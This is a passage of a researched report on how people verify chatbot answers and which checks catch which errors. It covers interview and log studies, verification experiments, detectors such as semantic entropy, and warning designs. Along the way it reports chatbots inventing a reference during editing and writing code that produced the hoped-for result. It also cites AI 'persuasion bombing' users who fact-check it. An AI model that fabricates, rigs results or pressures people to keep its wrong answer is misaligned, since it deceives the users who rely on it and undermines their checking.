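People also worry less about errors when they supply the text themselves. One of Ryser and colleagues' respondents, who mostly asks for help shortening and rearranging their own writing, was unsure whether hallucinations had ever been a problem. This use is probably safer than asking for facts, but a chatbot added a false reference to a commentary that Topaz had asked it only to polish.

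### One researcher's routine

Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students who worked as researchers at an American university. The hour-long interviews took place between May and September 2025. All but one of the students used LLMs. Thirty-one described checking output against something other than an LLM, 12 compared answers from different models, and 22 had stopped using LLMs for some tasks the models could in principle have done.

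One student reads a chatbot's answer and then verifies it elsewhere. Another opens several chatbots at once and compares their output. Sometimes users know enough to spot an error themselves, as when a chatbot told one student to sterilise frogs with ethanol, which would have killed them.

A doctoral student who analyses data in R, a programming language for statistics, said that asking ChatGPT for whatever the analysis needed saved a lot of time at first. Later the student realised they had forgotten how to set up a data frame, R's basic table, because ChatGPT had been doing it every time.

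Two failures in quick succession changed how the student worked. The student spent two hours trying to get ChatGPT to carry out a complicated data operation that the student didn't understand well enough to describe, then learned the operation from documentation and videos in half an hour. Soon afterwards, a graph stayed the same whatever data the student put in, because ChatGPT's code contained a function that generated the kind of result the student had hoped to see.

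The student now starts with the documentation, Google Scholar or Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. If those don't help, the student asks ChatGPT for an idea, then takes it back to those sources. The student also uses ChatGPT as a starting point for literature searches, and for questions that one might otherwise ask another person or that don't need a completely accurate answer. The student's lab has since banned LLMs for entering data and generating text.

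This order has a big advantage over checking a finished draft. When a chatbot's suggestion leads the student to a paper or a manual, the student still has to read that source before using the suggestion. If the suggestion is false, the search will probably fail before anything reaches the analysis, whereas a false statement in a finished draft stays in unless somebody decides to look it up. The routine is slower, though, and nobody has measured how many errors it prevents. The student also admitted to still struggling not to rely on the chatbot too much.

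As the graph suggests, users can also make a habit of changing the input to see whether the output changes. If it stays the same, they have found a fault without reading the code. Someone who asks a chatbot to analyse a spreadsheet could alter a few numbers and run the analysis again.

Some people decide that checking isn't worth the trouble. One student stopped using LLMs to find research papers after getting too many fake ones, because sorting through them could take longer than an ordinary search. This is a sensible response to an unreliable tool, but newer models fabricate far fewer references, and someone who gave up on LLMs in 2025 may never learn that they have improved.

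### Use that colleagues don't know about

Fifteen of the 36 students chose carefully whom to tell about their use of LLMs. One told friends about it in a bar but kept quiet in the lab about using AI for scripts. Another was ashamed of getting help with writing. Seventeen mentioned stigma, and 16 said their institution had no policy on LLM use, so they had to guess what would get them into trouble. In Resume Now's April survey, 15% of workers said they had used AI tools without telling their manager.

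A second reader is less likely to catch a chatbot's errors when the writer hides having used one. A manager who believes that a colleague found the references in the library, as happened with the two senior lawyers at Pinsent Masons, has less reason to check that they exist than one who knows that a chatbot suggested them. A rule that punishes people for admitting they used AI can therefore make errors harder to catch.

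The University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* cites a survey in which 40% of American workers said that in the past month colleagues had sent them "workslop", which is AI-generated work that looks good but doesn't help with the task. The recipients were presumably often guessing that AI had produced it, and some of it may have been ordinary bad work by people. But if they were right, many workers are leaving the checking to whoever reads the document next.

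### What conversation logs record

Companies that run chatbots can see what users type, so they don't have to rely on users' memories. Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, used AI classifiers to look for 11 behaviours in 9,830 conversations from a week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. In 12.3% of these conversations, Claude produced what the company calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool.

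When users wanted an artifact, they gave Claude more detailed instructions but checked its work less often. The share of conversations in which they clarified their goal was 14.7 percentage points higher than in other conversations, and the share in which they specified a format was 14.5 points higher. The shares were lower for checking facts (by 3.7 points), pointing out missing context (by 5.2 points), and asking Claude to explain its reasoning (by 3.1 points).

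Anthropic suggests that people may ask fewer questions about work that looks finished, but it also offers two less worrying explanations. Facts may matter less for some artifacts, such as the design of a web page. Users may also check the work outside the chat, by running the program or showing the draft to a colleague.

That last possibility limits what logs can show about checking in general. A student who verifies every answer elsewhere would leave no sign of it in the conversation, and a classifier might well have counted the Pinsent Masons solicitor's repeated questions to the chatbot as checking.

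Anthropic also found that users who built on earlier replies were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who accepted the first reply and moved to a new task. The company recommends staying in the conversation. Some of this difference may come from conversation length alone, because Anthropic counted a behaviour if it appeared anywhere in a conversation. A user with a 5% chance of questioning the reasoning in each message has about a 10% chance of doing so at least once in two messages and a 40% chance in ten.

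### Watching people with a search engine at hand

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded the web pages that 199 participants visited while answering questions with a chatbot's help. Each participant got six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. The chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, with links to sources, and was right for three questions and wrong for three. A button opened a Google search for the question, and participants could also use any other website or chatbot. They earned 10 pence for each correct answer.

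Most of the 199 people checked either all six questions or none. Eighty-two visited ordinary websites (pages other than chatbots and AI summaries) for every question, 63 never did, and 54 did for some. If each person's chance of checking each question had been 60%, about nine people would have checked all six and about one would have checked none.

The accuracy of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether people visited a website. Their trust in chatbots mattered much more, and those with high trust were less likely to look elsewhere. People were also somewhat more likely to visit a website if they thought the question was difficult for a chatbot. Perceived difficulty was a poor guide to the chatbot's errors, because it led people to reject correct answers as well as wrong ones.

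Yazan and colleagues treat trust as something participants brought to the task, but they measured it afterward. Participants who checked would have found that the chatbot was wrong about half the time. This could have lowered their trust, which may explain part of the link between low trust and checking. The all-or-nothing pattern is the stronger finding because it doesn't depend on how they measured trust.

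The experiment also puts the low click rates on chatbots' citations in a different light. Pages that the chatbot had linked to made up only 1% of the ordinary pages that participants visited. Most of those who checked did a new search, which the button made easy. A count of clicks on citations would have missed nearly all of this checking. (More visits to ordinary websites didn't predict more correct answers, so looking things up and finding the error are different matters.)

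Half of the participants used a warm chatbot, which began its answers with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. They checked its answers about as often as participants with the neutral version did, but agreed with wrong answers more often. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided what to trust.

These people probably checked more than they would have at home. They had to install a browser extension that recorded their visits, and most of those who started the survey left when they learned about it. Those who stayed knew researchers could see which pages they opened, and they always had a search button in front of them.

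### Copying, editing and being talked round

Visits to websites don't show how people use an answer. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the mouse and keyboard actions of 77 people from two universities who had a chatbot and a search engine side by side. The researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's answers. Participants had 15 minutes for each of three tasks: ranking 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a 700-word article and planning a trip to Copenhagen.

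Software divided the recordings into 10- to 60-second windows and grouped similar ones. Liu and colleagues then compared these groups with how much the planted errors had affected each person's final work. Of the 154 groups, 54 held up when tested on other recordings, and 18 of those had clearly high or low overreliance.

In the trip-planning task, people who kept more of the errors were copying and pasting five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept fewer errors pasted text one to three times a minute and sometimes edited it afterwards. They were also more likely to begin by reading the task on their own. Several said they had an outline in mind before using the chatbot, which gave them something to compare its answer with.

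People differed in a similar way on the ranking task. Some went back to the chatbot for each item and copied the position it gave. Others read its answer, then ranked the items themselves. One of them had asked about conditions on the moon and how each item could be used, and worked out the order from the answers.

The finding about copying is partly true by definition, because a person who pastes a paragraph containing three planted errors keeps all three unless they edit it. Participants also had little time, and the researchers had told them to use the chatbot and warned them that they might earn less if they didn't take the experiment seriously. The study is therefore better evidence of what overreliance looks like than of why people overrely.

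Doubting a chatbot's answer may not be enough to prevent overreliance on it. Nine people paused for a long time, then typed and retyped a question to the chatbot about its answer. One asked how something could be useful on the moon when there was no air. These nine people still had high overreliance scores, and one said the chatbot had "convinced me". The researchers had instructed it to defend its errors with plausible reasons, so an ordinary chatbot might have backed down. But Deloitte cites a study in which AI responded to workers' fact-checks with "persuasion bombing", a barrage of arguments for its original answer.

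The nine suspected an error, which many people in the experiments on wrong advice never did. They then asked the chatbot that had made the error to settle the matter. Looking up whether matches burn on the moon would have been quicker than arguing with the chatbot.

### Where people's accounts differ from their behaviour

Yazan and colleagues also asked the 199 participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, so readers can compare what the participants described with what they did.

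| | Always or every question | Sometimes | Never, or no mention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How participants described their checking | 33 | 115 | 51 |
| Visits to ordinary websites | 82 | 54 | 63 |

Most participants (115 people) said that they checked answers only in some cases, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Yet at least 61 of them must have visited ordinary websites either for all six questions or for none. This suggests that people describe their checking as more selective than it is, although six difficult questions could all have met a person's condition for checking, and some people checked with another chatbot instead.

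In this study, more than twice as many people checked every question as said they always check. By contrast, people seem to exaggerate how often they click links, because they report clicking far more often than Pew's recordings suggest.

Professionals sometimes leave a chatbot's summaries unchecked. Some of Ryser and colleagues' respondents said that they always verify a chatbot's output but also admitted to using its summaries without checking them. One person who had asked for many summaries became worried only after seeing an example of a hallucination in the survey. People may think of a summary as a shorter version of a document they already have rather than as new information. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the article was on the same screen as the chatbot, yet one participant with high overreliance gave the summary only a "rough review" and found it basically consistent with the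 article.

Whether someone checks a chatbot's answer probably depends more on who asked for it than on whether it's wrong. People who distrust chatbots are more likely to check, and people who know the subject well may be too. People also say they check when the stakes are obvious or an answer looks odd. If an employer tells staff to verify anything important, each of them has to decide what counts as important. Staff who always check will continue to, but those who never check may still not do so because they feel that nothing they've asked for was important enough.

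People who check a chatbot's output have to decide when to stop. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an article in which Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, calls this part of the "verification burden." Writers usually know when a draft is good enough, but someone checking a chatbot's draft doesn't know whether it contains an error, where it might be or what it would look like. Finding nothing after half an hour could mean that the draft is fine or that the checker has been looking in the wrong place.

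## What each kind of check catches and costs

A check that finds nothing is reassuring only about the kinds of error it could have found. Looking up a paper's title, for example, can't show that the paper says the opposite of what the chatbot reports. Checks take anywhere from a few seconds, for asking a chatbot again, to several hours of an expert's time.

### Looking up a reference

To check a reference, the reader searches for its title or DOI (a paper's permanent identifier) and compares the authors, year and journal with the record. This catches nearly all wholly invented works, but only if the reader compares more than the title. Of the 30 fabricated references confirmed in *Testing Our Foundations*, 17 combined a real title with the wrong authors, venue or year.

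Software can look up references, but it raises many false alarms. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* tested five tools on 104 references from three documents. Of the references, 33 had a problem, such as a wrong title or a DOI that led nowhere, and 71 were fine.

| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
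| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

HalRef flagged about three-quarters of the good references and about three-quarters of the bad ones, so its flags on this test didn't help tell them apart. Its developer built it for papers in one conference's format, which may explain the poor result. RefChecker did much better. At the rates measured, it would flag about 26 references in a paper with 50 references and one fake, almost certainly including the fake. Checking only the flagged references would save about half of the manual work, but 25 of the 26 flags would be wrong.

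*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) recommends sending flagged references to a person instead of rejecting them automatically. It also warns that current tools are unreliable when the reference is real but the claim attached to it is false.

### Opening the source and finding another one

Opening the cited source is the most direct way to catch an unsupported citation or an altered quotation. The reader finds the passage, then reads enough of the surrounding text to see what a figure includes and leaves out. This may take two minutes for a news story and half an hour for a long report. It fails if the source is wrong or out of date, because the answer will still match it.

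To catch that kind of error, the reader needs an independent source, one that didn't get the fact from the first source. Five websites that repeat the same news agency story count as one source.

Searching for evidence doesn't always settle whether a claim is true. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), Niwa, Yamada and colleagues had three professional annotators check 1,913 claims that models had made about rumours on Japanese social media. The annotators had about nine web pages per claim, from vetted sites such as those of ministries and newspapers, but for 29% of the claims they found no evidence that settled the matter either way. In such cases, writers have to decide whether to keep a claim that may well be true but that they can't confirm.

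A source's date also matters, because nearly half of the questions behind these claims had answers that could change over time. A reliable page from last year could support a claim that is now false.

### Recalculating

Redoing a sum in a spreadsheet catches wrong totals, percentages and units. It takes little effort, and the reader doesn't need a source if the answer shows its inputs. But it tests only the step from the inputs to the result. It would have missed the problem with ChatGPT's misleading statistic about extreme weather, which was the choice of total rather than the arithmetic.

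The reader therefore has to compare the inputs with their source as well, and software can do part of this. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system that helps assessors write reports on damaged medical devices. It checks that dates, identifiers and numbers in the draft match the case file exactly, allowing only differences in format. For ordinary sentences, it measures how close their meaning is to the file's text. The system caught over 83% of the hallucinated details among the dates, identifiers and numbers, and 72% of the fabricated statements. This works because the case file contains what the report should say, but most questions people ask a chatbot come with no such document.

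### Asking the same model again

Asking a chatbot the same question again can expose a guess, because the chatbot chooses its words partly at random and may give a different answer. It is less likely to expose a mistake the model learned in training. Suppose a model has no good information about someone's birthday and gives each of five dates a 20% chance. Three separate answers will all match only 4% of the time (5 × 0.2³). If the model instead learned a wrong date in training and gives it a 95% chance, all three answers will be that date 86% of the time (0.95³).

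Disagreement between answers is therefore a useful warning, but agreement shows only that the model is very likely to give that answer, which may be wrong.

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an error that repeats when the question is asked again and one that changes. When asked three times what sport Masahito Noto plays, a model answered baseball every time, but he plays football. When the question was who composed *The Mission*, the three answers were "various", James Horner and The Doors, but the composer was Ennio Morricone. In the four small models tested, between 16% and 77% of errors were repeated, depending on the model and the questions.

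Researchers have built error detectors on this principle. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the two best-known ones. SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, collects several answers and looks for contradictions. Semantic entropy, published in *Nature* in 2024, groups the answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls into group i, the entropy is

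−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

If ten answers split by meaning into groups of six, three and one, their entropy is 0.90. If all ten have the same meaning, their entropy is zero, whether they are right or wrong.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study by staff of the bank BNY, looked at questions that models got wrong. All the sampled answers had the same meaning, and therefore zero entropy, in 39% of these cases on one set of trivia questions and 99% on summaries of financial texts. The 99% may be partly an artefact of the software, which compared overall similarity and could easily treat two summaries as the same when only one figure differed.

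Pawar and colleagues also measured how well entropy separates wrong answers from right ones. They used AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62 on seven sets of questions. Detectors that also used the model's word-by-word probabilities often did better, but an ordinary chat window doesn't show those probabilities.

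Asking again may also become less useful as models improve. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared models of different sizes from two families. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next than smaller models did, but about as many that they repeated in all 15 extra answers. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. Part of that gap follows from the definition, since repeated errors are those where the answers don't vary. Darshan and colleagues noticed the same circularity in their own results. When they tried measures that didn't depend on how they had sorted the errors, their gap shrank but didn't disappear.

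Rewording the question doesn't solve the problem either. In *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), most errors on a test of common misconceptions persisted however the researchers worded the question, while errors on a medical test were more often random. It's better to ask again in a new conversation, because in the old one the first answer is part of the model's input and can influence the second.

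### Asking a different model

A second model from another company may not share the first one's mistake, because it was trained differently, but models learn from much of the same text and often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

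A made-up example shows why this gives false comfort. Suppose two models each get 10 questions in 100 wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on only one question, and would choose the same wrong option on it about a third of the time. Only about 0.4% of the answers they agreed on would then be wrong. Now suppose they are both wrong on the same six questions and give the same wrong answer to 80% of those. They would agree on 86 right answers and about 5 wrong ones, so about 5% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. That is half the 10% error rate of one model alone, but a user who assumed the errors were independent would expect 0.4%.

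More encouragingly, Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which one model repeated the same error, a larger model from another family consistently made that error on only 9.6%. This is compatible with the 60% because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues also included those that the second model got right. Tan and colleagues' questions were also open-ended, which allowed many more wrong answers.

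Taking a vote among several models has a different problem, which is that the weaker ones can outvote the best. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models without web access. A majority vote got 84.3% right. That was better than the average model, which got about 75%, but worse than the best one, which got 90.5%. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. (This may be inflated if it includes questions that only one model missed, where there was nobody to disagree with.)

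The models' disagreements were more useful than their votes. On all but five questions, at least one model was right, so someone who looked up every question on which the models disagreed would have let at most five errors through. But that would have meant looking up at least 205 of the 305 questions, saving at most about a third of the work.

Researchers can also detect errors by measuring the probability that a second model assigns to the first one's words. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) gives an example in which one model states that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. A second model assigns "1942" a low probability, which flags a likely error. On a broad multiple-choice test, this method had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. On some trivia questions, the first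 model's uncertainty worked as well or better. The paper tested only small models.

Despite these limits, a second model can help. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, consulting other AI sources predicted more correct answers, but visiting ordinary websites did not. Users can reasonably treat disagreement between models as a reason to open a source, and agreement as weak evidence that the answer is correct.

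### Automated claim checkers

An automated claim checker splits an answer into single claims, searches for evidence on each, and uses a model to judge whether the evidence supports it. According to *EAVer* (2026), earlier checkers are expensive to run and often repeat the same searches for related claims. EAVer groups related claims and reuses the evidence.

The accuracy of models that check claims depends heavily on the test. The claim checker in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) was right 95.2% of the time on FEVER, a set of human-written test claims that can be checked against Wikipedia. Niwa and colleagues tested models on claims from real model answers and gave them text from the page that the human annotators had relied on. GPT-5.1 was right about 74% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 75%. On claims that directly answered the user's question, which matter most, they were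 right 71% and 67% of the time.

Even a score of 75% is just 22 points higher than a program would have got by approving every claim, since 53% of the claims were true and supported. Only 14% were false, so a checker could miss many of them and still have a decent overall score.

The surrounding text can also mislead a checker. When Niwa and colleagues showed one small Japanese model the claim and the key passage, it judged 54% of claims to be supported. When they added the original question and the full answer, the share rose to 93%, though they had told it to judge only the claim. The two commercial models were much less affected. At least with a weaker model, it's better to paste in one claim at a time.

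These programs are attractive because they cost less than human checkers. Niwa and colleagues paid three people a total of about $7.50 to check each claim from scratch. The average answer contained about 11 claims, so checking a whole answer cost around $85.

### Reading by an expert

All of these checks start from something in the answer, so they don't catch omissions. The main way to find an omission is for someone who knows the subject to read the answer and notice what is missing. Listing the essential points before reading probably helps, and some of the more careful people in Liu and colleagues' experiment did something similar.

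Omissions can be hard to see, as Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) show in *VArify*. They built a chatbot that answers questions about food using a database of scientific findings, and displayed what it had retrieved. When someone asked why spinach is good for gout, the software failed to identify spinach as a search term. The only sign of this was that a table of search terms listed gout but not spinach. They later had six researchers with food-science experience use an improved version, and concluded that users can't verify information that is missing from both the evidence on the screen and their own knowledge. The study was small, but this conclusion would probably hold in a larger one.

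Experts also miss things that are on the page, as the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study did. The Colombian researchers had legal specialists review every test question, and people edited 93% of the questions, but one answer option still read "thirty percent (10%)". The researchers found the mistake when they looked into why 14 of the 15 models had failed that question. An expert's time is better spent looking for what is missing or legally wrong, after someone paid less has checked the numbers and references.

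### Which check for which error

The entries in this table are judgements based on the evidence above, not measured rates. "Partly" means the check catches some errors of that type and misses many others. The last row gives rough estimates of effort.

| Error | Look up reference | Open source | Independent source | Same model again | Different model | Recalculate | Claim checker | Expert reading |
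| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fabricated reference | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Unsupported citation | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Invented fact | No | If cited | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Altered quotation | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Outdated fact | No | No | If newer | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
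| Wrong calculation | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Omission | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Best chance |
| Effort | A minute | Minutes | Minutes to hours | Seconds | Seconds | A minute or two | Seconds, plus reviewing flags | Hours per document |

### How many errors survive in a memo

For illustration, suppose a chatbot drafts a memo with 40 claims, and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. Suppose also that a check catches 80% of the errors it covers.

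Without any checks, the chance that at least one of the memo's 40 claims is wrong is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. If the writer checks every claim, each one's chance of being wrong falls from 5% to 1% (0.05 × 0.2), and the chance of at least one error in the memo falls to 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. If the writer checks half of the claims, that chance is 1 − (0.95²⁰ × 0.99²⁰), or 71%.

| What the writer does | Average errors left | Chance of at least one |
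| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks nothing | 2.0 | 87% |
| Checks 20 claims at random | 1.2 | 71% |
| Checks the 20 riskier claims | 0.6 | 43% |
| Checks all 40 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Checks all 40, then a colleague repeats the check and catches 20% of what is left | 0.3 | 27% |
| Checks all 40, then a colleague uses a different method and catches 80% of what is left | 0.1 | 8% |

Checking half of the claims removes 40% of the errors, but the memo is still more likely than not to contain one. The third row assumes that half of the claims have a 9% chance of being wrong and the other half 1%, so the average is still 5%. A writer who can identify the riskier half and checks only those claims gets most of the benefit of a full check for half the work. Rare facts, exact figures and quotations probably belong in the riskier half.

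The last two rows show the value of a different kind of check. A second reader who checks the same things in the same way will tend to miss the same errors. More accurate drafting also helps. If the chatbot's error rate were 1% instead of 5%, an unchecked memo would be as reliable as the fully checked one here.

Real errors tend to cluster, as they did in the reference lists that Rao and Callison-Burch tested. For the same average number of errors, clustering makes an error-free memo more likely, but a writer who finds one error should check the claims around it more closely. The calculation also covers only the 40 claims in the memo, not anything the memo leaves out.

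### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth doing if its expected benefit is greater than its cost:

chance of error × chance of catching it × loss avoided > cost of checking.

The loss avoided is the harm the error would do if it survived, minus the cost of correcting it now.

Suppose a case citation in a court filing has a 2% chance of being wrong, reading the case has a 95% chance of catching the error, and an uncaught error would cost $10,000 in penalties, wasted work and damaged reputation. The expected benefit of reading the case is 0.02 × 0.95 × $10,000, or $190. Five minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour costs $25, so the check is well worth doing, and it would still be worth doing if only one citation in 300 were wrong.

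An internal newsletter might mention the year a supplier opened its office. If the year has a 5% chance of being wrong, a check has an 80% chance of catching the error, and an uncaught error would cost $20, the expected benefit of checking is 80 cents. A four-minute check at $60 an hour costs $4. The writer should leave the year unchecked or, better, delete it, because a newsletter probably doesn't need it. If the same sentence later goes into a contract, an error would cost more, and the writer should check the year.

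The claim in the newsletter is more likely to be wrong than the one in the filing, yet only the one in the filing is worth checking. People who check whatever looks most doubtful will sometimes get this the wrong way round. (The rule also leaves out false alarms. If a check often leads the writer to delete true claims, that loss belongs on the cost side.)

The writer also has to compare the total checking time with the drafting time saved. Suppose the chatbot saves three hours of drafting on the 40-claim memo, and each claim takes four minutes to check. A full check takes 2 hours and 40 minutes, which leaves 20 minutes, and correcting one or two errors could easily use that up. If only 15 claims need checking, the writer spends an hour on them and saves two. If all 40 need checking and each takes five minutes, the writer loses 20 minutes by using the chatbot. Someone who drafts from the sources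 has already read them, so much of this checking is extra work created by using the chatbot.

Chatbots can save more time overall when their output is checked against a known file. Sigloch and Benzmüller say their system cut the time needed to create a report by 30%. But they evaluated their own software on one kind of report, and its checks missed some hallucinations.

### Rework and costs passed to colleagues

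The rule for deciding whether to check works best when the person who would do the checking would also bear the loss from an error. At work these are often different people. A writer who skips a check saves four minutes, but six colleagues who receive the memo may each lose ten minutes on a figure that doesn't add up.

The best-known evidence on such costs comes from *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Stanford University and BetterUp, which sells leadership coaching. In a survey of 1,150 full-time American workers, those who had received workslop said each incident took an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes to sort out (The Next Web, 2026). The researchers estimated the cost at $186 per worker per month, or more than $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 employees (The Next Web, 2026).

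The $186 a month and the $9 million a year don't seem to describe the same group. At $186 a month each, the cost for 10,000 workers would be $22 million a year. The $9 million fits if it covers only the 41% of workers who had received workslop in the past month, which would make the average over all workers about $76 a month. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* also gives a different number of respondents, 1,004.

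Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, makes the more basic objection that the survey never asked what people would have received without AI. Colleagues sent each other bad work long before chatbots, and those who now send workslop might otherwise have sent something just as poor, or worse. The survey asked about work that respondents believed to be AI-generated and "unhelpful, low quality, and/or seems like the sender didn't put in enough effort", but had no matching question about good AI-generated work or about time saved. It therefore can't support the headlines' claim that AI lowers productivity overall.

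Alex Liebscher, a research scientist at BetterUp, has since given a figure that partly answers this objection and greatly lowers the estimated cost. Liebscher told Jacobs, a journalist, that employees spend nearly two hours on each instance of workslop, about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI. That would make AI responsible for only about a sixth of the cost, or roughly $13 per worker per month averaged over all workers. This estimate is also uncertain, because respondents presumably had to guess how long the same work would have taken without AI.

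The survey is therefore weak evidence that AI adds to rework, and even weaker evidence of how much. It also covers more than factual errors, since a document can count as workslop for being long and confusing even if every sentence is true. No comparable study seems to have timed people as they found and fixed chatbot errors in colleagues' documents.

If the sender notes which claims they have checked and against what, recipients don't have to repeat those checks, and they know where to look first. At Pinsent Masons, such a note in the junior's email might have prompted the senior associate to look up the rule.

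## Warnings, confidence displays and forced pauses

The junior solicitor at Pinsent Masons apparently ignored the chatbot's repeated advice to check the rule. Designers have tried several other ways to get people to catch a chatbot's errors, which are meant to change different steps in the process.

A general warning, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", should make users more skeptical of every answer. A confidence score or a highlighted phrase should show users which sentences to verify first. Links to sources make verification quicker. An explanation lets users check the model's reasoning, though it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. A forced pause requires users to do something, such as answer a question, before they can rely on the chatbot's answer.

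### General warnings

General warnings are among the easiest aids to add, but their effects were the weakest and most mixed of any that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. In a randomised trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), the standard "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warning made no detectable difference to how much medical students followed the chatbot's diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues (2025) tried to discredit AI as a source of information before people read false claims it had written. This lowered people's general trust in AI but didn't significantly reduce the influence of the false claims.

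Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people an LLM's advice on number estimates and on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Some people saw a permanent disclaimer, some saw uncertain words highlighted, and others got advice that implied the answer without stating it. All three reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the experiment. But according to Blanchard and colleagues, the aids generally didn't make people better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice, and in some conditions people became more confident after choosing badly.

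One likely reason for the weak effects is that most people already know what a general warning says. In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 American adults, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). The respondents also marked which words they liked or disliked in sample notices. About four people liked "Verify the results" for every one who disliked it, compared with about 1.5 for "AI can make mistakes". The survey did not test whether the notices change what people do. Three of the paper's five authors work at Google, which has a commercial reason to prefer notices that don't dwell on errors.

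When a warning fails, it's hard to tell whether it failed to make people skeptical, to get them to verify the output, or to change how much they rely on it. Each problem would need a different remedy. All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues list examine reliance, but only six also examine verification and only two examine skepticism. Spearing and colleagues' experiment suggests that lowering people's trust in AI isn't enough.

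Companies may undo the effect of their warnings by advertising the same chatbot as reliable. A disclaimer may also give them little legal protection. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

### Warnings about particular weaknesses

It may help more to tell people where a system tends to fail. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave people descriptions of an AI system's typical mistakes in three kinds of task. Blanchard and colleagues report that these descriptions helped people detect errors and make better decisions about when to rely on the system.

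A specific warning for lawyers might say that the chatbot often invents the exact wording of little-known rules. A lawyer who reads it knows what to look up, whereas one who reads only that chatbots make mistakes has to check everything or guess what to check. But it isn't clear whether such a warning would make people check citations or figures more carefully than other content. None of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed compared different types of content. Some used only medical questions, for example.

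The warning at Pinsent Masons was also fairly specific, naming the text to verify and the website to use. This is only one case, but it shows that a user can ignore even good instructions. Still, some people in Kelley and colleagues' survey asked for this kind of help, including suggestions for checking results quickly and easily.

### How software calculates confidence

A program can calculate a confidence score from the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, used this method to colour the less certain words in an answer. Because a word may consist of several tokens, they averaged the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities and converted the result into an uncertainty score:

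uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability).

Suppose a model writes the word "uncertainty" as "un", "certain" and "ty", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The average log probability is −0.34, and exp(−0.34) is 0.71, so the word's uncertainty is 29%.

This score measures the probability the model gives its next word, not whether the sentence is true. The word "large" may get a low probability only because "big" would have fitted just as well, and a false date memorised in training may get a very high one.

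The program can also prompt the model to give a number for its confidence in an answer. The model generates this number in the same way as the rest of its answer, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that models often remain overconfident when they are wrong. The researchers used this method to get a single score for each answer. For a more detailed display, they had the model split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, then score each one.

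### What people do with the scores

Villavicencio and colleagues tested these displays on 192 people without medical jobs, who each answered eight hard medical questions. Each question came with an LLM's answer, and half of these answers were wrong. People could click on the links in the answer or search Google before deciding. A quarter of the participants saw no confidence information, and the rest each saw one of the three displays.

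| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Accuracy of final answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
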